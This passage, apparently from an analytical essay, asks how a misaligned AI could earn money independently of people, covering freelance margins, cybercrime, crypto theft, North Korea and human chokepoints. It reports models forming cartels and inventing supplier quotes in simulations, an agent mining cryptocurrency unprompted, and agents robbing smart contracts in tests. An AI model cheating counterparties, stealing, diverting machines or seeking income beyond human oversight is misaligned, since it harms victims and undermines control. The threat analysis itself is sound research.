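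Freelancers who sell AI work are under similar pressure. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Upwork had 90 per cent more contracts for generative AI and creative work in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13 per cent less. Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65 per cent, but a freelancer who completed as many contracts as before would have earned less.

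Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. In that work, education, work history and client ratings also became less useful for predicting whom a client would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Sellers earn little margin when buyers choose mainly on price.

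Larger projects seem to have held up better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it fits Huxiu's account of experienced freelancers who use AI to serve more clients and charge more because they take responsibility for a complicated result. An AI agent would find such work harder to get than a job designing a batch of logos, because the client would have to trust the agent.

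An invented example shows how competition affects an AI's profit margin as computing gets cheaper. Suppose an agent sells work that costs its rivals 20 dollars an hour in computing but, because its software is better, costs the agent only 5. Competition holds the price at the rivals' cost, so the agent charges 20 dollars an hour and keeps 15, before fixed costs of 1,500 dollars a month. Suppose also that the computing cost of this work falls by a factor of 10 each year for both the agent and its rivals. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, so the rate in this example is near the slow end of their range.

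| | Price per hour | Agent's computing cost | Margin per hour | Hours a month to cover fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $20.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 | 100 |
| After one year | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 1,000 |
| After two years | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.15 | 10,000 |

After two years the agent is still four times as efficient as its rivals, but its hourly margin has fallen by 99 per cent. If its costs had stayed at 5 dollars an hour, it would have started losing money after about seven months.

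An AI can make up for low profit margins more easily than a person can, because it can run many copies of itself. Fourteen copies working day and night could supply 10,000 hours of work a month. But the AI would need customers for all those hours, and every other seller can run copies too.

Prices may also fall more slowly than costs. Pay per contract on Upwork fell by 13 per cent in a year rather than 90, perhaps because people still do much of the work. If the agent's price fell by only 13 per cent in the first year, it would charge 17.40 dollars for an hour of work that cost it 50 cents, and its margin would grow. An AI that entered such a market early could earn good profits until enough competitors arrived.

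### What could keep prices above cost

The agent in the example earns a margin only because it is better than its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep. Fable 5 produced acceptable work on nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, but an agent that rents Fable 5 has no advantage over anyone else who rents it. The best score before these two models was 4.17 per cent, so a system that led the field could fall far behind within months. A misaligned AI that was itself an unreleased model, better than anything on the market, would keep its lead only until a developer released an equally good system, unless it could pay for research and training on the scale that developers do.

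Keeping a method secret can protect its profit margin for longer, particularly in trading, where there are no customers to inspect it. Secrecy stops helping once someone else finds the same pattern in the data, and large purchases can reveal what a trader is doing.

The most durable profit margin would come from customers who cannot go elsewhere, and some models have tried to create such customers in simulations. Fable 5 planned to make a competing vending business depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The instructions in Vending-Bench push models to maximise profit, and no regulator can fine them, so their behaviour shows what they may do under those conditions rather than what would work in a real market.

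Cartels were fragile even in the Arena, a simulated vending competition. Each member gains by charging slightly less than the agreed price, as long as the others keep to it. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all its runs. Opus 5 also made up rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers, and it paid customers very little in refunds.

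Some of the money in these simulations may therefore have come from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. The model still joined some price cartels, but it did so less than earlier models and also earned less. This is weak evidence that cheating raised earnings, because it comes from one model that may simply have been worse at business. In a real market, suppliers and customers who had been cheated could refuse to deal with the agent again.

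Copies of a single AI might hold a cartel together better than rival models did, because they could share one goal and one account, so they would gain nothing by undercutting each other. They would still lose customers to any outsider who could do the work and would accept a smaller profit.

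## Money an AI could take through cybercrime and cryptocurrency

An AI that lived by theft would not have to win or keep customers, undercut rivals, or get the consent of the people whose money it took. In that respect, theft is more like oil income than freelancing is. It also has three of Beblawi's four features of rentier income: outsiders supply the money, a small operation can collect it, and that operation can keep it. The fourth feature is that rent makes up most of the recipient's income. Whether theft could do that for an AI depends on how much there is to steal and how regularly the AI could steal it.

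### What criminals collect

Fraud brings in far more than hacking does. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up the losses that people and companies, most of them American, reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The total for 2025 was 20.9 billion dollars, 26 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as much as in 2020. Fraud made up 85 per cent of it, and fake investments alone cost victims 8.6 billion dollars.

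Ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, accounted for only 32 million dollars of these losses. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low, partly because some victims report an attack without stating their losses. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has a better estimate. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the ransoms paid in 2025 at 820 million dollars, and the company expects the total to reach about 900 million as it traces more payments. Cryptocurrency thefts came to more than 3.4 billion dollars, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025).

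Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026) gives a much larger figure, Chainalysis's estimate that wallets linked to illicit activity received at least 154 billion dollars in 2025. Most of this money was not stolen. The total includes whatever sanctioned governments and companies received, which they may have earned through ordinary trade.

The fraud figures show what victims lost, and criminals keep less than that because they have costs. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans 7.2 billion dollars in 2025. The FBI attributes them largely to organised groups in South-East Asia that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. Most of that work is winning a stranger's trust over a long series of messages. A language model could write those messages for very little money, so fraud may be the crime in which an AI would have the greatest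 advantage. Complaints related to AI made up 893 million dollars, or about 4 per cent, of all reported losses in 2025. The true share may be higher, because victims can't always tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. As far as anyone knows, people ran the frauds that used AI.

### Damage is not income

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread by itself to computers around the world, locked them and demanded at least $300 to unlock each one. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that it did about $1 billion in damage. Its operators, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, later withdrew bitcoin worth about $140,000, so the program did about $7,000 of damage for every dollar they collected. Few victims paid, and people soon learned that paying did not reliably restore the files. The program was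 stopped after seven hours by an off switch that the operators seem to have left in it by accident.

NotPetya, which appeared the following month, did about ten times as much damage and brought in only about 10,000 dollars. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to destroy data in Ukraine. Even gangs that attack for money do far more damage than they collect in ransoms. According to Chainalysis, a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did about 2.5 billion dollars in damage, three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

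Forecasts of the harm from AI-assisted hacking therefore tell us little about how much an AI could earn from it. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack software. The group's median estimates of the annual damage from programs like WannaCry rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. If attackers collected as little relative to the damage as WannaCry's did, 10 billion dollars of damage would bring them 1.4 million dollars. A more competent extortionist would collect a larger share, but an AI that wanted money would still have little reason to copy WannaCry.

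### What AI agents have stolen in tests

Researchers have measured theft by AI most precisely with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out automatically by fixed rules. A mistake in the rules can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. Researchers can have an AI agent attack a copy of the blockchain and count how much it takes, without anyone losing money.

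In a study that Anthropic published in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten AI models between them robbed 207 of these again, taking 550 million dollars. Because the models may have read about the older attacks during training, the researchers also looked separately at attacks that took place after the models' training data ended. Three models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took at most 4.6 million dollars from those contracts, and two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of that sum.

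Over the previous year, the amount that the leading models could take from the recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months. At that rate, after about another year it would have exceeded all the cryptocurrency actually stolen in 2025. But the contracts in this test held a fixed amount of money, so the growth could not have continued, and Xiao and colleagues expected it to level off.

Knowing that a contract has a flaw also spares a thief much of the work. To see what the agents could earn without that help, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two flaws worth $3,694 altogether. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218.

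Even with free computing, the profit would have been only $3,694, because the flaws gave access to no more than that. In the study's collection of past attacks, the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no clear connection with how complicated the attack was.

Other people also found both flaws. An independent hacker rescued the money that one flaw put at risk and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents discovered the other flaw, a thief used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

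*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 past attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 57.4 million dollars using only about 480 dollars' worth of computing, while the older GPT-5.2 took 9.2 million. But the agents had a great deal of help, because they knew which contract was flawed, which part of its code contained the mistake and what kind of mistake it was. Many of the attacks were also public knowledge long before the companies trained the models. When the agents had to find and classify the flaws themselves, the best scored 37.5 out of 100.

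According to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, thieves took 972 million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency in 207 hacks in the first half of 2026. (Blockaid, a security company, counted slightly more than 1 billion, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026*.) Attacks on smart contracts made up 125 of the 207 hacks, but 76 per cent of the money was stolen by attackers who got hold of the keys or systems that control large accounts. Another 24 million dollars came from a physical attack on a person. That leaves about 210 million dollars, the most an AI could have made in those six months by carrying out every smart contract theft itself.

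Such an AI would be well funded by the standards of a freelancer or shopkeeper, but it would have less money than a developer of leading AI models spends. To earn much more by hacking, it would have to succeed at the larger thefts, and tests on smart contracts don't show whether it could.

Criminals already use AI to extort money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies. The agent helped with the break-ins and with deciding how much to demand, which in some cases was more than 500,000 dollars. Anthropic did not say how much the victims paid. The case shows that an AI can do much of an extortionist's work, though here it worked for a person, who started the operation and would have received the money.

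No confirmed case of an AI funding itself through crime seems to be public. This is only modestly reassuring, because investigators often fail to identify thieves, and an AI that stole successfully would have good reason to disguise itself as an ordinary criminal.

### Computing as income in kind

An AI would spend much of its money on computing, so it might steal the computing instead. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that in March 2026 an intruder stole its key to an AI company's public models and used it for three weeks. The stolen credit would have cost about 600,000 dollars, though the company had given it to METR for free.

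At that rate a thief would steal about $10 million worth of computing a year, but few victims would take as long as METR did to notice. METR often uses models very heavily, which made the theft harder to spot. It also paid no bills for this account and couldn't set a spending limit on it. When METR noticed the increase, it cancelled the key, which ended the thief's income. It has since added alerts where it can.

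This kind of income is also less useful than money. A key to a company's models lets the holder query them on the company's own machines. A misaligned AI could use the key to run more copies of itself only if it were one of those models. Otherwise it would be using a different AI, which might refuse the work, and the company could read its requests. It also couldn't bribe a data centre's owner with the credit unless the owner wanted it or someone else would buy it.

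ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, may have done the reverse and used computing to make money. The company's researchers described the incident in *Let It Flow*, a paper from the end of 2025. During ROME's training, Alibaba's security systems raised alarms about the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers help maintain a coin's ledger and receive new coins in return. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a mistake in their own settings. But when they compared the times of the alarms with the training records, they found that the agent had started the activity without instructions to do so.

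It is much less clear why ROME did this. The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They did not show that ROME wanted money or planned to spend it. Mining software is common on the internet, and an agent that had seen a lot of it in training might run it without any such purpose. The paper doesn't report how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins, and no outside investigator seems to have confirmed the account. The incident is good evidence that an agent can divert its owner's machines to unauthorised work, but weak evidence that AI systems seek an income.

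Mining cryptocurrency would not be a very promising source of income for an AI. Miners of a cryptocurrency share a roughly fixed number of new coins each day, in proportion to the computing each contributes. If a day's coins are worth 1 million dollars, a miner with 1 per cent of the computing gets 10,000 dollars, and it still gets 10,000 if every miner doubles its computing. Processors built for AI can usually earn more by doing AI work, so mining on them makes sense mainly for someone who isn't paying for them.

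### North Korea

The government of North Korea is the closest human precedent for an AI funding itself through cybercrime. Garcia reports that Chainalysis attributes about 59 per cent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 to North Korea. According to Fortune (2026), the security company CrowdStrike puts the regime's total at 2.02 billion dollars, up 51 per cent on the year before, and expects the money to fund its armed forces and nuclear weapons. The regime has stolen more than 6.7 billion dollars over a decade, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*.

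North Korea's income from cryptocurrency theft is very uneven. In 2025 it took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, and about $560 million in all its other thefts combined. In the first half of 2026 it took $643 million, according to TRM Labs, and $577 million of that came from two thefts in April. A government can plan its spending much more easily around an oil field than around two or three successful thefts a year.

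North Korea also earns steadier money by placing skilled workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and keeping most of their pay. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2024 that these workers bring in between 250 and 600 million dollars a year. Many of them do the work they are paid for, so the income is partly honest, but their employers would not knowingly have hired them. An AI could earn money in the same way, and it would not need a false nationality if its employer believed it was a person.

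Nobody outside North Korea knows what share of the state's income these sources supply. The UN panel reported one member government's estimate that cyberattacks brought in about half of the country's foreign currency. That is a large share of what it can spend abroad, but most of the economy runs without foreign currency. South Korea's central bank estimates the North's economy at roughly 30 billion dollars a year, so even the record thefts of 2025 were worth about 7 per cent of it. In the Arab states Beblawi described, oil paid for nearly the whole budget. By that standard, theft has not made North Korea a rentier state, even though it is the world's most successful cryptocurrency thief. It still relies on its own people to grow food, mine coal and serve in the army.

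North Korea also needs help from outsiders, because stolen cryptocurrency is of little use to its weapons programme until somebody exchanges it for money or goods. *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes proceeds moving beyond the blockchain where the theft took place, through organised crime networks, human intermediaries and cash. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025 and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Launderers take a share and can cheat the thief or inform on him.

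The remote workers depend on outsiders too. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping such workers hold jobs at over 300 American companies, in a scheme that brought in more than 17 million dollars. An AI would probably need similar helpers wherever an employer wanted to see a face, an address or a tax form, and the police could arrest those helpers.

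North Korea's hackers work on its own territory, where the police protect them. The FBI publicly blamed the country for the $1.46 billion Bybit theft within days, but the North Korean government carried on as before because nobody was willing to invade a nuclear power over the theft. An AI running on rented machines has no territory, however skilled it is at hacking. If investigators traced a theft to it, the owner of the machines could turn it off the same day.

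### Why theft does not grow like an oil field

Theft differs from oil drilling because its victims can respond, and ransomware victims have responded by paying less often. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 78.9 per cent of victims paid in 2022 and about 64 per cent in 2024, while Chainalysis puts the figure for 2025 at 28 per cent. Criminals claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024 but collected 8 per cent less money. The table shows what these figures imply, using a baseline of 100 attacks in 2024.

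| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 150 |
| Share of victims who paid | 64% | 28% |
| Victims who paid | 64 | 42 |
| Total ransoms | $892 million | $820 million |
| Average ransom (2024 = 100) | 100 | 140 |

So about a third fewer victims paid, and those who did gave about 40 per cent more on average. The fall may be smaller than this suggests, because the count of attacks comes from the criminals' own websites. Some gangs relisted old victims or copied names from other gangs, which makes the share that paid look lower than it was. But total ransoms have barely changed for two years, while the gangs have been busier than ever.

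Better backups are part of the explanation, and they can reduce ransoms by a larger proportion than they reduce recovery time. Suppose a factory loses 1 million dollars for each day it is closed and can restore its systems from backups in six days. Paying the ransom would restore them in two, but only half of the gangs keep their word. If the factory pays, it will be closed for four days on average, so paying saves two days and is worth at most 2 million dollars. If better backups let it recover in three days, paying saves only half a day on average and is worth at most 500,000 dollars. Halving the recovery time has cut the largest ransom worth paying by three quarters.

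Fraud is an important exception. Reported losses have risen every year since 2020 despite repeated warnings. The FBI says one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, but such scams took $7.2 billion in 2025 alone. A company hit by ransomware can hire specialists and buy backups, while a retired person who answers a scammer's friendly message usually has no such help. Scammers can also always find new people to approach. If an AI could keep increasing its income from any crime for several years, that crime would probably be fraud.

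Large-scale theft also attracts organised opposition. In May 2025, police from several countries seized servers and made arrests in an operation against software that many ransomware gangs shared. Chainalysis thinks actions like this raised the gangs' costs but did not greatly reduce the number of attacks. Companies and police can also sometimes freeze or seize stolen funds. A misaligned AI would be in more danger than a gang, because an investigation into a theft might reveal that the thief was an AI acting against its developer's wishes, and investigators could then shut down every copy of it they found.

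AI can also help potential victims protect themselves. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, checking one contract cost $1.22 on average, but finding one with a flaw cost $1,738 because the agent had to search through so many sound ones. Owners have to check only their own contracts, and can do so before putting any money in. This favours defenders if they run the check, but it may be too late to fix older contracts. Many cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain, and among the changeable contracts that Huang and colleagues used in their test, the best agent repaired fewer than one in four.

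An AI that was merely good at breaking into networks would be entering a small and crowded market. Chainalysis cites counts of as many as 85 active extortion groups. Brokers who sell access to hacked networks received only about 14 million dollars in 2025. The average price of that access fell from 1,427 dollars in early 2023 to 439 in early 2026, which the security company Darkweb IQ attributes partly to AI tools that have greatly increased the supply of cheap access.

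The same thing may be happening to theft from smart contracts. Cryptocurrency hacks of all kinds rose from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 207 in the first half of 2026, but the typical one took only about 219,000 dollars. TRM Labs attributes the increase to the growing number of contracts to attack. Cheap AI agents could produce the same pattern, and they are available. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, took 44.7 million dollars and cost 37 cents a case to run, about a sixth as much as GPT-5.5.

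Because there are so many thieves, each has good reason to take everything at once. Olson's stationary bandit can take less because he keeps other thieves out. A hacker who finds a flaw and takes only a tenth of the money leaves the rest for whoever finds the flaw next. An AI would have the same reason to take everything unless it could protect its victims from other thieves.

An AI far better than every other hacker could steal the most, because it might escape this competition for a while. It could find flaws that nobody else could see and choose when to use them. Huang and colleagues estimate that smart contracts hold tens of billions of dollars. But unlike an oil well, which keeps producing, a drained contract would yield nothing more, since its victims would have no reason to refill it. Much of the money is also in coins whose value depends on people's willingness to hold them, so a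 thief who took a large part of it would have to sell just when everyone else wanted to sell too.

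## When an AI's income would stop depending on people

An oil-rich government needs foreign companies to buy its oil, banks to receive the payments and engineers to keep the wells running. It can ignore most of its subjects because few of them do any of these jobs. An AI with its own money would need people to pay it, to hold and transfer its money, to supply its computing and electricity, and to build and repair its hardware. It might escape one of these needs long before the others. An AI that stole its money would not need customers, for example, but an exchange could still freeze what it had stolen.

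Much also depends on how many people refuse. If one person refuses, the AI can probably find someone else. If a whole country refuses, it has to look abroad, and if nearly everyone refuses, there may be no substitute.

### People who pay

If 10,000 customers each pay an AI 100 dollars a month, losing one of them costs it 0.01 per cent of its revenue. If a single company pays the whole 1 million dollars, that company can end the AI's income by cancelling. Even a seller with thousands of customers may find nearly all of them through one marketplace, such as Upwork, which could close its account. A country could also forbid its companies to buy from the AI, which would then have to rely on sales in other countries.

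People can refuse to pay a misaligned AI only if they know they are dealing with one. Someone who hires it thinking it is a freelance bookkeeper has no reason to stop paying. People who know what it is may keep paying anyway. If the AI's bookkeeping is 20 dollars cheaper than anyone else's, a customer who boycotts it loses 20 dollars and makes almost no difference to its income. So unless a government makes them stop, every customer may keep buying, even if they would all like the AI to fail.

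Theft needs no willing buyer, although extortion still needs a victim who agrees to pay. Even then, individual refusals can do little to reduce what extortionists collect. A far smaller share of ransomware victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, but the gangs collected almost as much money.

An AI that trades needs someone on the other side of each trade, but that person seldom knows or cares who the trader is. Whether an AI trades or steals, it depends far more on the firms that hold its money.

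### Firms that hold and move money

After thieves took 1.46 billion dollars from Bybit in February 2025, other exchanges and cryptocurrency companies tried to freeze the money as it moved. That April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84 per cent of it had been frozen, or roughly 55 million dollars. The Defiant reported in *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* that Bybit's tracking site later showed more than 868 million dollars had "gone dark", meaning investigators could no longer follow it. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, firms can still freeze such funds at three stages, but the opportunity passes quickly.

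A freeze worked much better when thieves robbed the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether, the company that issues the stablecoin USDT, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, froze more than $1.5 billion of it within 30 minutes, by its own account in The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea for both this theft and the one from Bybit. Tether could freeze USDT by itself, but most of the money taken from Bybit was in ether, a cryptocurrency that no company issues, so stopping it required many firms to act in time.

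Only Tether can release tokens it has frozen, though other firms might handle the holder's future income. The company says it has frozen more than $7 billion in tokens, mostly connected with fraud and theft, and has returned about $1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement.

Governments can lose access to their reserves this way too. In April 2026 Tether froze two accounts holding $344 million, acting on information from American officials. The next day the US Treasury identified the accounts as belonging to Iran's central bank. An AI whose money was frozen would be in a weaker position than Iran, because it would have no embassy to protest through and no oil to sell instead.

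Bitcoin has no issuer either, and an owner can keep the secret keys that control it without a bank or an exchange. Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, held his own keys, according to the American government. In October 2025 the government announced that it had 127,271 of his bitcoins, then worth about 15 billion dollars, and asked a court to let it keep them. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* describes this as the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Prosecutors allege that the money came from fraud and forced labour, which Prince Group denies.

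It is much less clear how the government got the coins. *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*, by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that an unknown hacker apparently stole them in 2020 and that they lay untouched until 2024. The court filings ICIJ reviewed contain no account of what happened next, and a Chinese agency has suggested that the United States was behind the theft. The case therefore isn't evidence that any firm's refusal stopped the money, but it shows that an owner who deals with no bank can still lose everything to whoever obtains the keys. An AI that kept its keys on a rented computer would be relying on the people who run that computer.

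British police obtained a similar fortune by seizing devices in London in 2018. The devices gave access to more than 61,000 bitcoins, worth about 5 billion dollars in 2026. Their owner, Zhimin Qian, had bought the bitcoins with money from an investment fraud in China. In October 2026 a judge ruled that Chinese law would decide whether her victims own any of them, according to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026). Eight years after the seizure, Qian could no longer spend the bitcoins, although the courts still had not settled who owned them.

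Both fortunes were also worth only what other people would pay for them. The value of the Prince Group bitcoins fell from 15 billion dollars to about 9 billion in the five months after the American announcement, though no government or firm was trying to reduce it. Even if nobody can freeze a misaligned AI's money, the AI can spend it only where somebody accepts it, and it would mainly want to spend it on computing.

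### Suppliers of computing and electricity

An AI that rents all its computing from one company stops running if that company closes its account. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, the site went down and took about five weeks to return with another host. Parler's staff could look for that host while the site was down, but an AI that had been shut down could look for one only if copies of it were running elsewhere.

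A country's refusal affects more machines, but the machines can move to other countries. When the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining in 2021, China had nearly half of the world's mining computers. The computing power behind bitcoin fell by about half within two months, then recovered by the end of the year. Miners had shipped machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan, and some had quietly started up again in China. By September the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance again traced about a fifth of bitcoin mining to China. The ban cost miners a great deal of money, but they could continue because other countries were willing to sell them electricity.

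An AI that bought its own computers would no longer need a company to rent them to it, but the electricity company could still refuse to supply power. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so the supplier would know where it was. The AI could buy generators, but it would still need people to deliver fuel and replace worn parts.

Refusals also differ in how soon they take effect. A power cut stops a computer at once, or when its batteries run out. If companies only refused to sell an AI new chips, it could keep using its old ones for years.

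### Workers who build and repair the hardware

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will need human workers. Cotra studies AI risk at METR, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute the figure. These people would include miners, power station crews and chip factory staff.

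An AI could replace almost any one of these people, but some groups would be much harder to replace. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Cotra regards it as the main bottleneck in their production. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

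British coal miners have both won and lost disputes by refusing to work. In a dispute they won, they stopped working overtime in November 1973 and went on strike the following February. They made up about 1 per cent of the country's workforce, but power stations ran largely on coal. From January to March, the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The government called an election and lost, and the next government gave the miners a large pay rise.

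The miners went on strike again in March 1984. This time the government had built up stocks of coal, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners went back without an agreement. Coal was nearly as important as it had been a decade earlier, but the government had found ways to do without the strikers.

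### Why a small share of costs can matter so much

An AI that spends only 2 per cent of its budget on human technicians may still depend on them heavily. The damage from losing them depends on whether anything else can do their job, which their share of the budget doesn't measure.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Suppose technicians account for 2 per cent of an AI's costs, machines account for the rest, and the number of machines stays the same. If a share L of the technicians keeps working, a standard formula gives output as a fraction of its normal level:

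Y = [0.98 + 0.02 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The formula for output becomes L^0.02 if σ is 1 and L if σ is 0. The table shows how much output the AI loses.

| How well machines replace technicians | Half refuse | 90% refuse | 99% refuse | All refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (σ = 2) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Less well (σ = 1) | 1% | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| Badly (σ = 0.5) | 2% | 15% | 66% | 100% |
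| Not at all (σ = 0) | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The technicians' share of costs is the same in every row. If half of them refuse to work, the first three rows are almost identical, so an AI that easily survives a small strike learns very little about how a general strike would affect it.

Real economies are still in one of the lower rows. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100 per cent. Without anyone to work on farms, the tractors and harvesters would stand still. She thinks removing the machines instead would reduce harvests by well over 90 per cent. People and machines can both be essential to the same harvest, so the machines' great value is not evidence that people have become unnecessary.

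Workers who can't be replaced can also demand much more than their usual pay. Suppose an AI earns 100 million dollars a year, pays its technicians 2 million and has other costs of 70 million, so it keeps 28 million. If the technicians stop work together and nobody can replace them, they can demand up to 30 million before the AI would do better to close. If 40 million of the other costs went on equipment it has already bought, closing would not recover that money, and the technicians could demand as much as 70 million in the first year.

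If the AI could hire other technicians within ten days at twice the pay, the current ones could get only about $2.7 million above their usual pay in the first year. They would also get little if they bargained separately, since each would fear a colleague might accept less. In practice, an AI would probably face several essential groups, and they couldn't all take the whole surplus. But its profit would be safe only while none of them organised.

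### The missing outside buyer

Beblawi's rentier ruler depends mostly on foreigners, who have little interest in how he treats his subjects. An AI could be in a similar position if only one government, such as the American one, tried to shut it down. Customers in other countries would then correspond to the ruler's foreigners, and their payments would be external rent if they greatly exceeded the AI's costs.

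If humanity as a whole opposed an AI, the AI could sell only to members of the population that wanted it gone. They could end its income by refusing to buy, as tenants can end a landlord's income by leaving his fields. Even a large revenue would therefore not protect the AI the way oil protects a sultan who can sell it abroad.

People have never all refused the same thing, but international sanctions have come close. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Oil had supplied almost all of the country's export earnings, and most of that income stopped. Saddam Hussein still stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003.

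One reason is that Jordan kept importing Iraqi oil and smugglers took more of it across other borders. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank, estimated that Iraq earned nearly 11 billion dollars by selling oil outside United Nations control. The boycott also hurt ordinary Iraqis, so from December 1996 the United Nations let the government sell oil through an account that the UN controlled, mainly to pay for food and medicine. These sales came to about 64 billion dollars by 2003.

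Saddam Hussein's government also lived off its own people by printing money to pay its bills, which made their savings nearly worthless. By the end of 1995, a dollar bought about 3,000 dinars on the black market. The government distributed monthly food rations, which kept many people alive and made them more dependent on it.

Under sanctions, Iraq still had farmers, soldiers and a currency that its people had to use, so its ruler could survive the loss of most of his outside income. An AI without workers of its own would have nothing like this to fall back on, so his survival is little evidence of whether an AI could survive a boycott. The trade that evaded the sanctions is more relevant, because it shows how hard it is to stop everyone from buying something useful. People might also relax a boycott of an AI if hospitals or power stations had come to rely on its services.

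North Korea shows that a sanctioned government can get by with few partners. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which the United States and ten allies set up, estimated that stolen cryptocurrency supplied about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024 (Protos, *CHART*). The team counted at least $1.19 billion stolen that year, according to WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025), so the country's total foreign income would have been about $3.6 billion.

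The same team found thousands of North Korean computer workers in at least eight countries. *New Report Reveals the Alarming Reach of North Korea's Crypto Hackers* (Kim, 2025) reports that brokers based in China, Russia and Cambodia helped turn the stolen cryptocurrency into cash. North Korea can survive the hostility of most governments because China and Russia, its two largest neighbours, do not want it to collapse. An AI would be in a similar position if one government with enough power stations and chips thought it useful against a rival.

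Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems need, because the number affects how much such exceptions matter. An AI that needed a million workers would have difficulty finding them if nearly every government objected. If it needed only a few thousand, she notes, willing or coerced people might be enough. A boycott could then fail even if almost everyone supported it.

### Financial and material independence

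An AI would be financially independent if no identifiable person or firm could stop its income by refusing to deal with it. It might achieve this with thousands of small customers in many countries, money at several institutions and computing from competing suppliers. It could then replace any customer, institution or supplier that refused.

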